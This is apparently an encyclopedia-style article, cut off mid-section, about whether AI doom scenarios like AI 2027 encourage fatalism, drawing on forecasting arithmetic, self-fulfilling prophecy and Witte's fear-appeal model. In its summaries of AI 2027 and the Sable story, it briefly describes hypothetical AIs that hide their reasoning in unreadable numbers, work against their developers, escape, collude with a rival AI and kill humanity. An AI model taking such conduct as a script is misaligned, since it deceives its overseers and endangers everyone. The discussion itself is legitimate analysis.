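# Fatalism and the framing of AI catastrophe as inevitable

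## The worry about doom scenarios that seem inevitable

A doom scenario is a detailed story, with dates, of how advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could lead to human extinction or to a permanent loss of human control. People who think the danger is real write such stories partly in the hope that readers will take it seriously and act. Critics reply that the stories can have the opposite effect. A reader who follows events month by month to the end of the world may conclude that the outcome is settled, and then lose heart, stop paying attention, or decide to build the technology themselves because someone else will anyway. The critics object to inevitability framing, which means presenting an outcome as bound to happen whatever anyone does. An author can do this even while denying that the outcome is inevitable.

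The best-known example is *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit that forecasts the future of AI. According to the nonprofit's *About Us* page, four people wrote the content: Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI; Eli Lifland, a forecaster; Thomas Larsen, who had founded an AI policy group; and Romeo Dean, a computer science student at Harvard. The blogger Scott Alexander then rewrote it in a livelier style. The story follows a fictional American company that uses AI to speed up AI research while a Chinese rival stays close behind. It has two endings, and humanity loses control in only one of them. Almost a million people visited the site in the first few weeks, by the AI Futures Project's own count. Vice President JD Vance read the scenario, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

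The case for worrying about AI can be made without a story, by arguing in general terms that a system far more intelligent than people would find some way around them. The AI Futures Project wrote a detailed scenario instead, because much of what its team learned came from having to be specific. Kokotajlo gave an example to the journalist Jasmine Sun in jasmi.news' *forecasts vs. fiction*. While preparing the scenario, his team ran war games, and in one of them the players asked their imaginary AIs to design a lie detector that worked, something nobody on the team had been thinking about before. Two governments could then check every day whether the other side's leaders were cheating on a treaty, so treaties that had looked hopeless became possible. The president also used the device to test his own officials' loyalty, which set off a coup and a countercoup.

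Dates help too. Kokotajlo thinks that a writer who commits to a year can turn out to be wrong in public, and that two people who have each written a scenario can compare them and find where they diverge. But every added detail makes the whole story less likely to come true. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview on a podcast about AI risk research, Lifland said the team wanted the story to be as plausible as it could be, given how much detail it contained.

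### Despair, disengagement and acceleration

Madeline Clarke reported in eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) that some people fear scenarios like AI 2027 will foster fatalism, or even reckless acceleration in the name of winning the race. Her statement contains at least three claims, which are worth separating because they concern different people and require different evidence.

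One claim is that doom scenarios drive readers to despair. A single discouraged reader proves that this can happen. To show that it's common, a researcher would have to randomly assign people to read either the scenario or a text on the same subject without the story, then compare how hopeless the two groups feel. The researcher should ask both groups again some weeks later to distinguish despair from a passing low mood.

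Another worry is that doom scenarios cause disengagement: people stop following the subject, never write to their representative, or leave a job in AI safety. Disengagement is a change in behavior, and it can occur without despair. Some people work harder when they're miserable, while others feel fine and do nothing. Questionnaires about mood or intentions therefore can't settle whether a scenario causes disengagement. Good evidence would record what readers did over the following months and compare it with what similar people did who hadn't read the scenario. That is hard to collect, because people who drop out of a cause rarely announce it.

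Another difficulty, according to the sociologist Michael Biggs (2011) in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, is that experiments tend to understate what a belief can do, because people who know they are in a study suspect a trick. His example is an operation for angina that at first relieved pain impressively. Later trials with sham surgery showed that the operation had no physical effect, and the sham surgery produced a weaker placebo effect than enthusiastic surgeons had produced when they operated for real. By the same reasoning, a paid volunteer who reads an extract of a doom scenario in a survey may react less than someone who reads the whole of it on a friend's urgent recommendation. But the volunteer could also react more, since most people outside a survey skim.

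The remaining claim, that doom scenarios encourage acceleration, concerns a much smaller group of company executives, investors and officials. If they come to believe that superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) is arriving soon regardless, they may conclude that it is best to get there first. The AI Futures Project's scenario, AI 2027, includes this argument. When the public turns against the fictional company in October 2027, the tech industry and the intelligence agencies answer that artificial general intelligence is inevitable and that America has to be first. Kokotajlo told jasmi.news that he worries about real companies using AI 2027 in pitches to investors and citing it to justify cutting corners on safety.

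Nobody can run a randomised trial to test whether AI 2027 changed the decisions of AI company heads. An investor presentation that quoted the scenario would be some evidence, but it would only show that somebody found it useful. To show that a decision would have gone differently without the scenario, one would want internal records from before and after, or testimony from people who were present when the decision was made.

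### Likely, certain and fated

Readers can come away from a scenario believing it is bound to happen, even when the text makes a much weaker claim. AI 2027 describes a modal scenario, the single most likely path among many, and such a path may itself be improbable. The AI Futures Project illustrated this by supposing that a market crash, a war over Taiwan and serious public unrest each have a 30 percent chance of happening, and that any of them would slow AI down. Because each is more likely not to happen, a writer who always picks the likeliest next step leaves out all three. Yet if the events are independent, the chance that none happens is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 percent, which leaves about a 66 percent chance that at least one does.

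Kokotajlo, Alexander and their co-authors have been fairly open about how uncertain their scenario is. They thought 2027 was the most likely single year for artificial general intelligence to arrive (the mode), but their medians, the years by which they thought it as likely as not to have arrived, were later. Alexander's *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, suggests reading the scenario as an "80th percentile fast scenario". Max Harms made the same distinction between mode and median in *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a response from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Kokotajlo says the probability that exactly this story will come true is extremely small.

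Even a very high probability, though, isn't inevitability. Suppose someone puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 90 percent if governments do nothing and 60 percent if they sign a treaty. She is a pessimist by any standard, but she thinks the treaty would remove a third of the danger, and she has every reason to campaign for it. These are conditional forecasts, claims about what follows if a stated thing is done. A fatalist would put both numbers at 100. Fatalism is the belief that an outcome will come about regardless of what one does, and what makes it paralysing is the word "regardless". (Someone who answered 90 and 90 wouldn't strictly be a fatalist, but she'd have just as little reason to bother with the treaty.)

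People often confuse fatalism with determinism, the view that earlier causes completely fix everything that happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* describes fatalism as the view that some or all events will occur no matter what we do, guaranteed by something like the will of the gods or divine foreknowledge. It contrasts this with determinism, which traces events to natural laws and causes. Human decisions are among those causes, so a determinist can believe that the present state of the world already fixes the outcome of the AI race and still lobby for a treaty, because the lobbying may help cause a good outcome.

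The ancient "idle argument" for giving up wrongly concludes that precautions are a waste of effort because you will either survive or not. *David Foster Wallace and the Challenge of Fatalism* (Blog of the APA, 2019) recounts the reply of the Stoic philosopher Chrysippus that precautions may be what saves you, in which case fate included the precautions too. The post also disputes the usual view that fatalism says action is useless. On its account, fatalism simply makes no reference to causes. Philosophers disagree about this, but the worry about doom scenarios concerns the belief that action is useless, whatever one calls it.

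It also matters what is supposed to be inevitable. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, and Axios summarised its position as the view that people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. Someone who holds that view is close to fatalism about the technology's arrival but rejects fatalism about its date and consequences, and a reader who hears only the first part would miss this.

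### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Predictions about people can change what those people do, because they hear them, whereas predicting the return of Halley's comet doesn't affect its orbit. The sociologist Robert Merton illustrated this in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) with a parable about a sound bank. A false rumour spreads that the bank can't pay its depositors. A few of them queue to withdraw their savings, and others see the queue and join it. Since no bank keeps all its deposits in cash, the bank runs out of money, and the reaction to the rumour has made it true. Merton also gives the example of two nations that each believe war is inevitable. Each arms in response to the other, and the expectation helps to bring on the war.

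Merton also noted the opposite case, a prediction that prevents what it predicts, which he called the "suicidal prophecy" and others call self-defeating. Suppose a water company warns a town that its reservoir will be dry by August. People stop watering their lawns, and in August there is still water. The forecast was false, in a sense, but it was useful because it led people to save water. This makes the record of any warning hard to judge. The town may remember a false alarm, while whoever started the rumour about the bank can cite its closure as proof that he was right.

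Publishing a doom scenario could make it more or less likely to come true. If it persuades companies to race, or persuades the people who might have restrained them to give up, it helps to fulfil itself. If it frightens governments into slowing down, it helps to prevent what it predicts, which is the stated aim of *AI 2027*. Despair that changes nobody's conduct is bad for the people who feel it but doesn't affect whether the forecast comes true. *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes a footnote from the scenario which says that some people mix prediction with recommendation in order to create a self-fulfilling prophecy, and adds, "We emphatically are not doing this". Whatever the intention, the same text can push an executive and a legislator in opposite directions, so its effect depends on all the reactions combined.

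Biggs gives a stricter test for a self-fulfilling prophecy. Someone must act on a belief in a way that makes it true, and the outcome would have been different if they had believed otherwise. The people involved must also mistakenly think that their belief merely reflected the facts. Biggs questions one of Merton's own examples, the claim that white Americans denied black Americans a decent education because they thought them less intelligent. He suspects that this belief was more a rationalisation for hatred and fear, and that changing it alone might not have opened the schools to black Americans.

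Kokotajlo's defence against the charge of acceleration takes the same form. He told jasmi.news that AI companies already want to go fast, and that if they didn't have AI 2027 to point to, they would point to something else. If he's right, the scenario gives them an excuse but doesn't change what they do. That may be true of a company that has already made up its mind, but the defence is weaker for people who haven't, such as an official who had never thought about superintelligence until he read the scenario.

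Sun also suggested to Kokotajlo that stories about AI takeover could influence AI systems directly, without going through human readers. AI systems learn from text on the internet, so a system might read these stories and act them out. Kokotajlo answered that developers should remove such stories from the training data, and that nobody should trust a system whose good behaviour depended on their removal.

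### The main positions

In Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, Saffron Huang and Jessica Dai criticise these scenarios as demoralising and report that AI 2027 discouraged a friend of Huang's who works in AI safety. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, according to eWeek, regards the more dire scenarios as speculative fiction that draws attention away from present harms such as bias and misinformation. His objection is separate and does not depend on the scenarios causing despair.

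Kokotajlo and his colleagues think people have to see where events are heading before they can change course. He told Sun that he would feel silly warning everyone about a cliff ahead while telling them not to mention it in case the bus driver hit the accelerator. He says the possibility that a warning could have that effect keeps him up at night a bit, but he thinks that the more people understand the dangers, the more likely someone is to slow down.

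Others think the larger problem is that too few people are afraid. Sun, who doubts many of AI 2027's predictions, worries that most people have a vague sense that AI might be big and scary and would rather not think about it. Liron Shapira of the show *Doom Debates* thought the scenario didn't go far enough. The AI Futures Project itself predicted that only 4 percent of Americans would name AI as the country's most important problem in Gallup's poll in 2027, even after AI systems had become capable hackers. That figure is limited evidence of calm, since the poll asks for the single most important problem. Climate change, which plenty of people worry about, had just scored 1 percent.

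These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different readers. Huang's friend already worked on AI safety and knew that AI might be dangerous. Sun is thinking of people who have barely considered that possibility. The same scenario could easily discourage the first kind of reader and alert the second, in which case whether it does more harm than good depends on how many of each it reaches and what they do next.

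## How a scenario makes its ending look unavoidable

Kokotajlo and his colleagues called the story in *AI 2027* one of many possible futures and gave it a second ending alongside the catastrophic one. Readers who come away thinking the catastrophe is inevitable have mostly got that impression from the storytelling, which uses ordinary techniques from thrillers and careful forecasting.

### Dates, curves and credentials

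The story follows a single dated timeline. Its chapters have headings such as "February 2027: China Steals Agent-2" and narrate events in the present tense, as if they were certain to happen. The AI Futures Project wrote the scenario by repeatedly asking what would happen next, so each event follows from the one before it, and readers rarely see the alternatives the writers rejected.

The story's dates also become more exact as it goes on, although the AI Futures Project is less sure of the later ones. Chapters set in 2025 and 2026 each cover several months, but from January 2027 every month gets its own chapter. In a box between the two, the AI Futures Project warns that its forecast up to the end of 2026 is much better grounded than what follows. During 2027 the AIs go from doing most of a research engineer's job to beating every human at every task. The team thinks this could plausibly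 happen up to five times faster or slower, which would take anywhere from about ten weeks to five years.

The scenario remained associated with 2027 anyway. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* covered an update in which the team expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s. Kokotajlo said the team's timelines had already been longer than 2027 at publication and were now a bit longer.

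The scenario's curves also rise smoothly. Kokotajlo and his colleagues track how much faster OpenBrain, their fictional American company, improves its algorithms with AI help than it would without. The figure climbs from 1.5 times in early 2026 to 3 in January 2027, 4 in March, 10 in June and about 50 in September, and it never falls. This is partly based on a real trend. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, found that the length of coding task they can handle doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that. The scenario depends on the trend continuing to speed up. Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, objects that the team assumes every apparent exponential will continue indefinitely. In December 2025 the team replaced the capability curve on its page with an actual trajectory from its model, after finding a mistake in how it had generated the original.

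Near the top of the page, readers also learn about the forecasters' records. Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative, and in a 2021 scenario Kokotajlo predicted American controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. The team also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from over 100 people. This is all relevant, and the team admits that the 2021 scenario got many things wrong. But forecasters can be scored only on questions whose answers are known, and nobody has a track record of predicting how governments will respond to machines smarter than humans. Dai pointed out on Reboot that anyone who makes a lot of predictions will get some right, and can then argue that those were the ones that mattered.

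### A few deciders and a public that can't stop them

In the story, a handful of figures identified by their jobs make almost every decision, among them the President, China's General Secretary and OpenBrain's CEO. Early in 2027 only about 200 company researchers, 50 government officials and several spies know what OpenBrain's best model can do. A committee's vote then decides the ending, and Huang found it bleak that two people changing sides could make the difference between extinction and flourishing. Because the vote could go either way, the ending isn't inevitable, but it can look that way to anyone who isn't on the committee.

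The story also depends on one American company being far enough ahead for its choices to determine the outcome. Harms doubted that any would be. The AI Futures Project answered that most industries have a leader, and that once AI systems are rapidly improving AI, even a small lead in time becomes a big gap in ability. The project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) starts by observing that several companies were by then competing for the lead, and it gives OpenBrain two rivals only a month behind.

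The public reacts to events in *AI 2027*, but opposition rarely changes their course. Ten thousand people protest in Washington in late 2026. After a whistleblower leaks evidence in October 2027 that OpenBrain's model may be working against the company, there is a "massive backlash", Congress issues subpoenas, European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, and 20 percent of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. Rival companies ask for regulation too late, and Chinese overtures about arms control lead nowhere. Kokotajlo and Lifland dismiss Congress and the courts in a footnote as too slow, too divided or deferential to the President, and too out of the loop. The one real exception is the backlash, which helps bring about the committee whose vote decides the ending.

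Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that accounts of AI catastrophe tend to leave out social conflict. He mainly criticises two accounts of gradual disempowerment, in which people lose control bit by bit rather than in a sudden takeover. In both, feedback loops only make things worse, and society slides towards disaster "without meaningful opposition". He thinks history makes this unlikely. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and people have already gone on hunger strike over AI. The workers whom AI displaces may also organise better than the weavers did, since many are highly skilled professionals.

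The objection only partly applies to *AI 2027*. Jedlička says that a scenario like it, with its arms race and domestic confrontation, "may be closer to reality" than the gradual accounts. He also concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, which is roughly how protest goes in *AI 2027*. Still, his argument shows that a writer whose scenario has resistance fail every time would have to explain each failure, because people will almost certainly resist.

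*The Stories We Govern By* (2025) finds that competing accounts of AI, not just those predicting doom, all present the technology's path as predetermined, which narrows the range of policies that seem possible. People worried about extinction push for centralised control, accelerationists reject regulation, and some critical scholars regard reform as futile.

The most technical objection of this kind comes from Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he argues that the catastrophic ending gives the leading AI godlike powers while everyone else's abilities stay roughly where they are. This is hard to reconcile with the scenario's own timeline, in which cancer and ageing are cured by 2029. In mid-2030 the AI kills almost everyone with bioweapons that spread quietly before it triggers them. Buterin replies that better air filtering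 might cut transmission fourfold, telling infected people immediately might cut it threefold, and modestly boosting people's immune systems might cut it 1.5-fold. Together these make a factor of 18, which he thinks is enough to stop even measles from spreading. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, the second strongest can put lamps and filters in our buildings.

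Buterin argues that people wouldn't have to win such a war outright, because a good chance that an attack would partly fail might be enough to deter it. He admits that his defences only work if the AI's puppets don't control the world's physical security, if the AI can't hack everything at once, and if it hasn't persuaded people not to defend themselves. These conditions don't hold in *AI 2027*, where the American and Chinese AIs have struck a deal and the second strongest AI isn't on humanity's side. But Buterin has identified an assumption behind the ending, that nobody else keeps up. The story treats this as "a foregone conclusion", while he thinks policy can change it. He hasn't shown that the ending is impossible, and he still favours slowing superintelligence down.

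### Likely steps and unlikely stories

A story like this convinces readers partly because picturing an event makes it seem more likely. Before the 1976 American presidential election, John Carroll asked people to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning (*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, 1978). Those who had imagined a Carter victory then rated it more likely than did those who had imagined a Ford victory, although nobody had given them any new information. The usual explanation is that people judge how likely something is partly by how easily it comes to mind. The result applies only roughly to readers of *AI 2027*, who follow someone else's version instead of imagining their own, though they also spend much longer at it.

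Detail can also mislead by making a scenario seem more likely. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, asked some professional forecasters at a 1982 conference to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked others to estimate the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would suspend relations. The second scenario can't be more likely than the first, because every case of it is also a case of suspended relations. Yet the forecasters' average estimate was 0.47 percent when the question mentioned the invasion and 0.14 percent when it didn't. The invasion supplied a reason for the break in relations, which made the break easier to believe.

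*AI 2027* is full of specific detail. In its scenario for July 2027, 25 percent of Americans approve of OpenBrain, 60 percent disapprove and 15 percent aren't sure. Including the undecided makes the invented poll feel like real data, but the added detail makes the whole account less likely to be right.

A story made of likely steps can be much less likely than most people expect. Suppose a story has ten steps, each with an 80 percent chance of happening once the earlier ones have. A reader who considers the steps one at a time will find each of them plausible, but the chance that all ten happen is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 percent. For the full story to have even odds, every step would need a chance of about 93 percent. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), defenders of scenario writing answer that spelling out the steps makes critics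 say which one they reject. That is an advantage, but a critic can agree that each step is likely and still think the whole story is unlikely.

Marcus applies the same reasoning with much lower numbers. He supposes that *AI 2027* depends on eight independent developments, each with a 5 percent chance, and gets about four chances in 100 billion. At 80 percent each, the same eight steps would give 17 percent, so his tiny result comes almost entirely from choosing 5 percent. The steps also aren't independent, because the later ones are much more likely if AI has already automated coding.

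Neither calculation gives the probability of catastrophe, which could arrive by many other routes. Lifland told AXRP that the team gave maybe a 10 or 20 percent chance to the goal its AI ends up with, because any exact guess about an AI's goals is unlikely to be right. If that guess is wrong, the scenario is false, but people are safer only if the other possible goals are more benign. Much of the dispute about AI risk is over whether they are, and multiplying the probabilities of the steps in one scenario can't settle it.

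The AI Futures Project's own example of a market crash, a war over Taiwan and public unrest shows how a modal scenario goes wrong even when its authors choose well. With a 30 percent chance of each, and independence, the possibilities look like this:

| What happens | Probability |
|---|---|
| None of the three | 34.3% |
| Exactly one | 44.1% |
| Exactly two | 18.9% |
| All three | 2.7% |

A world with only a crash has a 14.7 percent chance, as does a world with only a war or one with only unrest. The world with no shocks is therefore the most likely single version, and a writer who must pick one is right to pick it. But a future with at least one shock is almost twice as likely as a future with none. A writer known as Yitzi published an alternative timeline in which all three shocks happen, which on these figures is far less likely than the original.

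The shocks may well not be independent, since a crash could easily set off unrest. If they always came together, the chance of avoiding all of them would rise to 70 percent. A longer list of independent shocks would lower the chance, to below 3 percent for ten shocks at 30 percent each. Leaving such shocks out makes the story faster as well as smoother.

### Huang's critique and Kokotajlo's reply

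Saffron Huang, who studies the effects of AI on society at the AI company Anthropic, made several of these complaints in a post soon after *AI 2027* appeared, and developed them with Dai on Reboot. She thinks trying to predict AI outcomes accurately is itself counterproductive. She argues that when people with impressive forecasting records present a story as objective, they create an illusion that its near-term events are basically inevitable, especially for the majority who haven't thought much about AI. She also says the illusion is intended, which is the weakest part of her case because the authors deny it and she offers no separate evidence about their motives.

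She also found the scenario hard to check, because the narrative is so smooth that she couldn't tell which claims rested on which research. The forecasters say their error bars are very wide, but they present a single trajectory and mention the uncertainty only after the reader is anchored to it. That criticism is a little unfair, since the team does show ranges for how quickly AI would advance after it masters coding. But the team concedes on AI 2027's research page that the main text couldn't fully justify several key forecasts, and Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that a lot of people seemed to have missed the research supplements.

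Huang's deeper objection is that the story gives readers no role. She works on AI for a living and still couldn't find anything in it that she might do. Companies in the scenario replace workers with AI as if this just happened, when in reality managers decide whether to do it. Safety researchers who are terrified of untrustworthy AI hand their own work over to AI with too few checks. International coordination, which is central to climate policy, hardly features even in the good ending. Huang would have liked the team to explain what drives AI progress and how people could change its direction. She wants people to think of the future as something they build. Dai compared the scenario to a climate scientist writing a novel about global warming and doing nothing more.

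According to Huang, Kokotajlo replied to the original post that his team doesn't want to create a self-fulfilling prophecy, but doesn't expect to influence events that much. He said a positive vision and policy recommendations would come later, and would make more sense to people who first understood where things were heading by default. He also assumes there are "no adults in the room", so he prefers a broad public conversation to having a few powerful people use their influence privately.

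Huang thought this made sense, but said that Kokotajlo probably underrates his influence, and asked why the team hadn't waited and published the scenario and the recommendations together. Kokotajlo's point about order is fair, because people who don't think superintelligence is coming will find a treaty to delay it absurd. But the detailed recommendations that Axios covered, including a verified slowdown by the United States and China, came fifteen months after the scenario, and many people will have read only the scenario. Even without a finished policy, the team could have marked the tipping points in the story and noted what someone could have done differently at each, as Dai suggested.

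### Whether a disclaimer can undo the story

Kokotajlo's denial to Huang was already in footnote 4 of the scenario, attached to a sentence that gives the team's goal as predictive accuracy. In the footnote, Kokotajlo and Lifland also say that they hope "what we depict does not come to pass". Huang asked why they had buried this in a footnote to an information box. Putting it in large type at the top of the page wouldn't have helped much, though, because a doctor can hope that a patient recovers and still think the case hopeless. A reader tempted by fatalism needs to know what anyone could change, and the footnote only tells them what Kokotajlo and Lifland want.

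Some of the scenario's other caveats do address that. In March 2027, OpenBrain's AIs stop reasoning in English and start thinking in long strings of numbers that people can't read. In a box that readers have to expand to see, AI 2027 says that AIs might still be thinking in English that mostly reflects their actual reasoning when they begin to automate research. People would then notice much more easily if an AI had acquired the wrong goals, and the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic". This is close to what Huang was asking for, because it identifies a technical choice that greatly affects the outcome.

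The caveats don't seem to have worked well. In November 2025, seven months after publication, the team added a note to the introduction explaining "to prevent misunderstandings" that it didn't know exactly when artificial general intelligence would arrive. Carroll's volunteers knew they were only imagining an election result, but imagining it still affected their expectations. Neither example is a proper test of the caveats, which would require giving people the scenario with or without them, then asking how likely the ending seemed and whether anything could prevent it.

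Caveats might even make a forecast more convincing. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) argues that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, look more reasonable and make their predictions more credible by criticising other people's grandiosity. In the essays it examines, both men distance themselves from AI hype before making sweeping predictions of their own. The AI Futures Project's remark that it had set itself "an impossible task" could have the same effect. But the paper analyses the essays and doesn't measure how readers responded. Its argument is also hard to refute, because if admitting uncertainty counts as a way of gaining authority, even a forecaster who admits it honestly is open to the same criticism.

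### A book with an "if" in its title

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute instead made a conditional forecast in the title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The title predicts what will happen if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, but not whether anyone will. The subtitle, *Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All*, is also conditional.

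The book does contain a story, about an AI called Sable that escapes its makers and ends up destroying humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares present it as one illustration of how things might go. They claim to know the destination and not the route, much as someone who sits down against a far stronger chess player can expect to lose without knowing which moves will do it. Finding a mistake in Sable's story therefore does little damage to their argument. (It also makes the argument harder to check.)

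They also call for an international agreement to stop anyone from building superintelligence, with monitoring of the large collections of chips it would require, and they ask ordinary readers to contact their representatives and join lawful protests. The book is far more certain than *AI 2027* that superintelligence would be fatal, but it is also much clearer about how to avoid building it than the scenario was when it came out.

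*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) summarises *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and *AI 2027* as saying that superintelligent AI will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade. This leaves out the "if" in the book's title, the other ending of *AI 2027*, and its authors' longer timelines. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) is more careful, and describes their shared claim as being that an AI which became too powerful "would eventually destroy humanity". Two academic papers can't show how most people read the book, but they do show that readers can miss the condition even though it is in the title.

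Readers have an understandable reason for missing the "if". Suppose a reader thinks there is a 95 percent chance that superintelligence would kill everyone if somebody built it, and a 95 percent chance that somebody will. Together these give about a 90 percent chance of catastrophe, so the condition barely lowers her estimate. If she came to think that a treaty could halve the chance of anyone building it, the figure would fall to about 45 percent, even though her opinion of the technology hadn't changed. How fatalistic she feels after reading the book therefore depends largely on whether she believes people can stop trying to build superintelligence.

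## Fear, efficacy and Witte's extended parallel process model

Decades before anyone published a scenario of AI doom, health researchers were studying why the same warning about cancer or AIDS leads some people to protect themselves and others to stop listening. They call such a warning a fear appeal, a message that tries to change what people do by describing a threat. In *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals* (1992), the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model to explain the different responses. She argued that fear itself makes people reject a warning, while thinking about the threat and what they can do about it makes them accept it.

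A typical fear appeal describes a danger as serious and likely, then recommends an action and explains that it works and isn't too hard. In *Generating Effective Risk Messages*, Witte (1995) observed that risk warnings often leave out the recommendation, and thought this might be a key reason people react badly to them. *AI 2027* left it out too, because Kokotajlo and his colleagues had put off their policy proposals until later. Witte applied the model to any message about how likely and how bad a danger is, whatever its author intended, so it covers *AI 2027* even if the aim was to predict events and not to frighten anyone.

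### Four beliefs and three responses

The model starts from four beliefs. Perceived threat consists of severity, which is how bad a person thinks the harm would be, and susceptibility, which is how likely they think it is to happen to them. Perceived efficacy consists of response efficacy, the belief that the recommended action would reduce the danger, and self-efficacy, the belief that one is able to take it. A person can have one kind of efficacy without the other. For example, a smoker may be certain that quitting would protect his lungs but also certain that he can't quit.

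People consider the threat first. If it seems trivial or irrelevant to them, they think no further about it and do nothing. Witte's example is radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground and can cause lung cancer. In 1988 American health officials announced that 80 million households should test for it. The tests were cheap and simple, and the problem was fairly easy to fix, but very few people responded. They underestimated how serious radon was and assumed that their own house had less than average. People who thought their home probably had a problem were more inclined to test.

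If the threat seems serious, people consider whether they can do anything about it. Those who think they can will turn to danger control, which means acting on the threat, as when someone worried about skin cancer starts wearing sunscreen. The others turn to fear control, which means managing the feeling. They may avoid the subject, decide that the warning was exaggerated, or resent whoever issued it for trying to manipulate them. Fear control also interferes with danger control, because a man who denies that he could catch AIDS won't ask his partner to use a condom. In Witte's account, perceived threat determines how strongly people respond, and perceived efficacy determines whether they deal with the danger or with their fear.

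Witte took most of these ideas from earlier researchers. According to *Appeal to fear in health care*, Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach reported in 1953 that people made anxious by a message may stop paying attention, turn on the person warning them, or avoid the subject. Janis and others also thought that moderate fear persuades people better than mild or intense fear. Howard Leventhal distinguished controlling the danger from controlling the fear. Ronald Rogers explained people's reactions mainly by what they believe about the threat and the remedy. Witte used the beliefs Rogers identified to explain why fear appeals succeed, the defensive reactions Janis and Feshbach reported to explain why they fail, and Leventhal's distinction to connect the two explanations.

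People switch from danger control to fear control at what Witte called the critical point, where perceived threat begins to outweigh perceived efficacy. People who are sure of the remedy never reach this point, so frightening them more makes them do more, while people who think nothing will help reach it immediately. Someone with moderate confidence copes with a growing threat until it suddenly seems insurmountable, and then she gives up. This could easily happen to a reader of *AI 2027*, where the AIs become more dangerous every month while the reader's power to affect them stays the same. If the model is right, a moderately hopeful reader could be alarmed at the start of the scenario's 2027 and no longer want to think about it by the scenario's summer.

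Telling people the danger is small may not help, because it gives them nothing to do. After Chernobyl in 1986, European governments tried to reassure people that their own reactors were safe. Witte cites a poll taken near two French nuclear power stations, in which only 11 percent of people wanted information about the risk of an accident. Forty percent wanted to know about measures to protect the public if one happened, and another 43 percent wanted to know about preventing accidents and the consequences of radiation exposure.

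### Efficacy minus threat

Witte also proposed a way to tell which process people are in before writing them a message. A researcher asks them to rate the four beliefs, then subtracts the threat score from the efficacy score. A positive result predicts danger control and a negative one predicts fear control. People in fear control are already frightened enough, so Witte recommends telling them about the remedy. People in danger control need reminding of both the threat and the remedy so that they keep acting against the danger.

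The table below applies a simple version of this rule to readers of a doom scenario. The scores are invented and run from 1 to 7. Each result is the average of the two efficacy scores minus the average of the two threat scores.

| Invented reader | Severity | Susceptibility | Response efficacy | Self-efficacy | Efficacy minus threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reader | 7 | 6 | 3 | 2 | −4.0 |
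| The same reader, once persuaded that a treaty would work | 7 | 6 | 6 | 2 | −2.5 |
| The same reader, also persuaded that she can help bring it about | 7 | 6 | 6 | 6 | −0.5 |
| Someone who thinks AI takeover is science fiction | 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 | −1.5 |

The ordinary reader thinks that human extinction would be as bad as anything could be, and that it's quite likely. She doubts that anything would prevent it, and doubts even more that she could help. Her threat score averages 6.5 and her efficacy score averages 2.5, so the model predicts fear control: she will probably put the scenario out of her mind or decide that it was overblown. Persuading her that a treaty would work, or that she can help to bring one about, would still leave her efficacy score below her threat score. For efficacy to exceed threat, she would have to give both kinds of efficacy the maximum of 7.

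Subtracting threat from efficacy is questionable because a 6 for severity and a 6 for self-efficacy measure different things and may not cancel out. A person who thinks AI takeover is science fiction also gets a negative score, which should mean fear control, but under the model's first step she would do nothing. Her score is misleading because the average includes the severity of extinction even though she thinks it will never happen. Witte notes that risk experts multiply probability by severity, which would give a threat score of zero to someone who gave extinction no chance. Averaging distorts scores more for extinction than for tooth decay, since nearly everyone will rate extinction a 7 for severity.

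Witte's actual formula handles the mismatched scales by first standardising the scores, expressing each as a distance from the average of the people surveyed. This makes the average result zero in every group. Unless everyone's result is identical, the formula will put some people in danger control and others in fear control, even if all of them are calm or all of them are desperate. The ordinary reader in the table could score positive if the other readers were even more hopeless than she was. The formula can therefore compare readers of *AI 2027* with one another, but it can't establish that the scenario has left most of them in fear control.

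Witte tested the formula in a pilot study of 40 students who had read a message about preventing AIDS. Those with positive scores had more favourable attitudes to condoms than those with negative scores, but the two groups did not differ to a statistically significant degree in whether they intended to use them. Those with negative scores were more inclined to avoid the subject and to feel manipulated. Witte described the results as preliminary. The students reported their beliefs and attitudes on the same questionnaire, so some may have said that condoms work because they already liked them.

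### What the experiments found

Researchers have since combined the results of many experiments in meta-analyses, which usually give effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much people differ from one another. An effect of 0.3 means that the average person who received a frightening message scored higher on the outcome being measured than about 62 percent of the people who didn't receive it.

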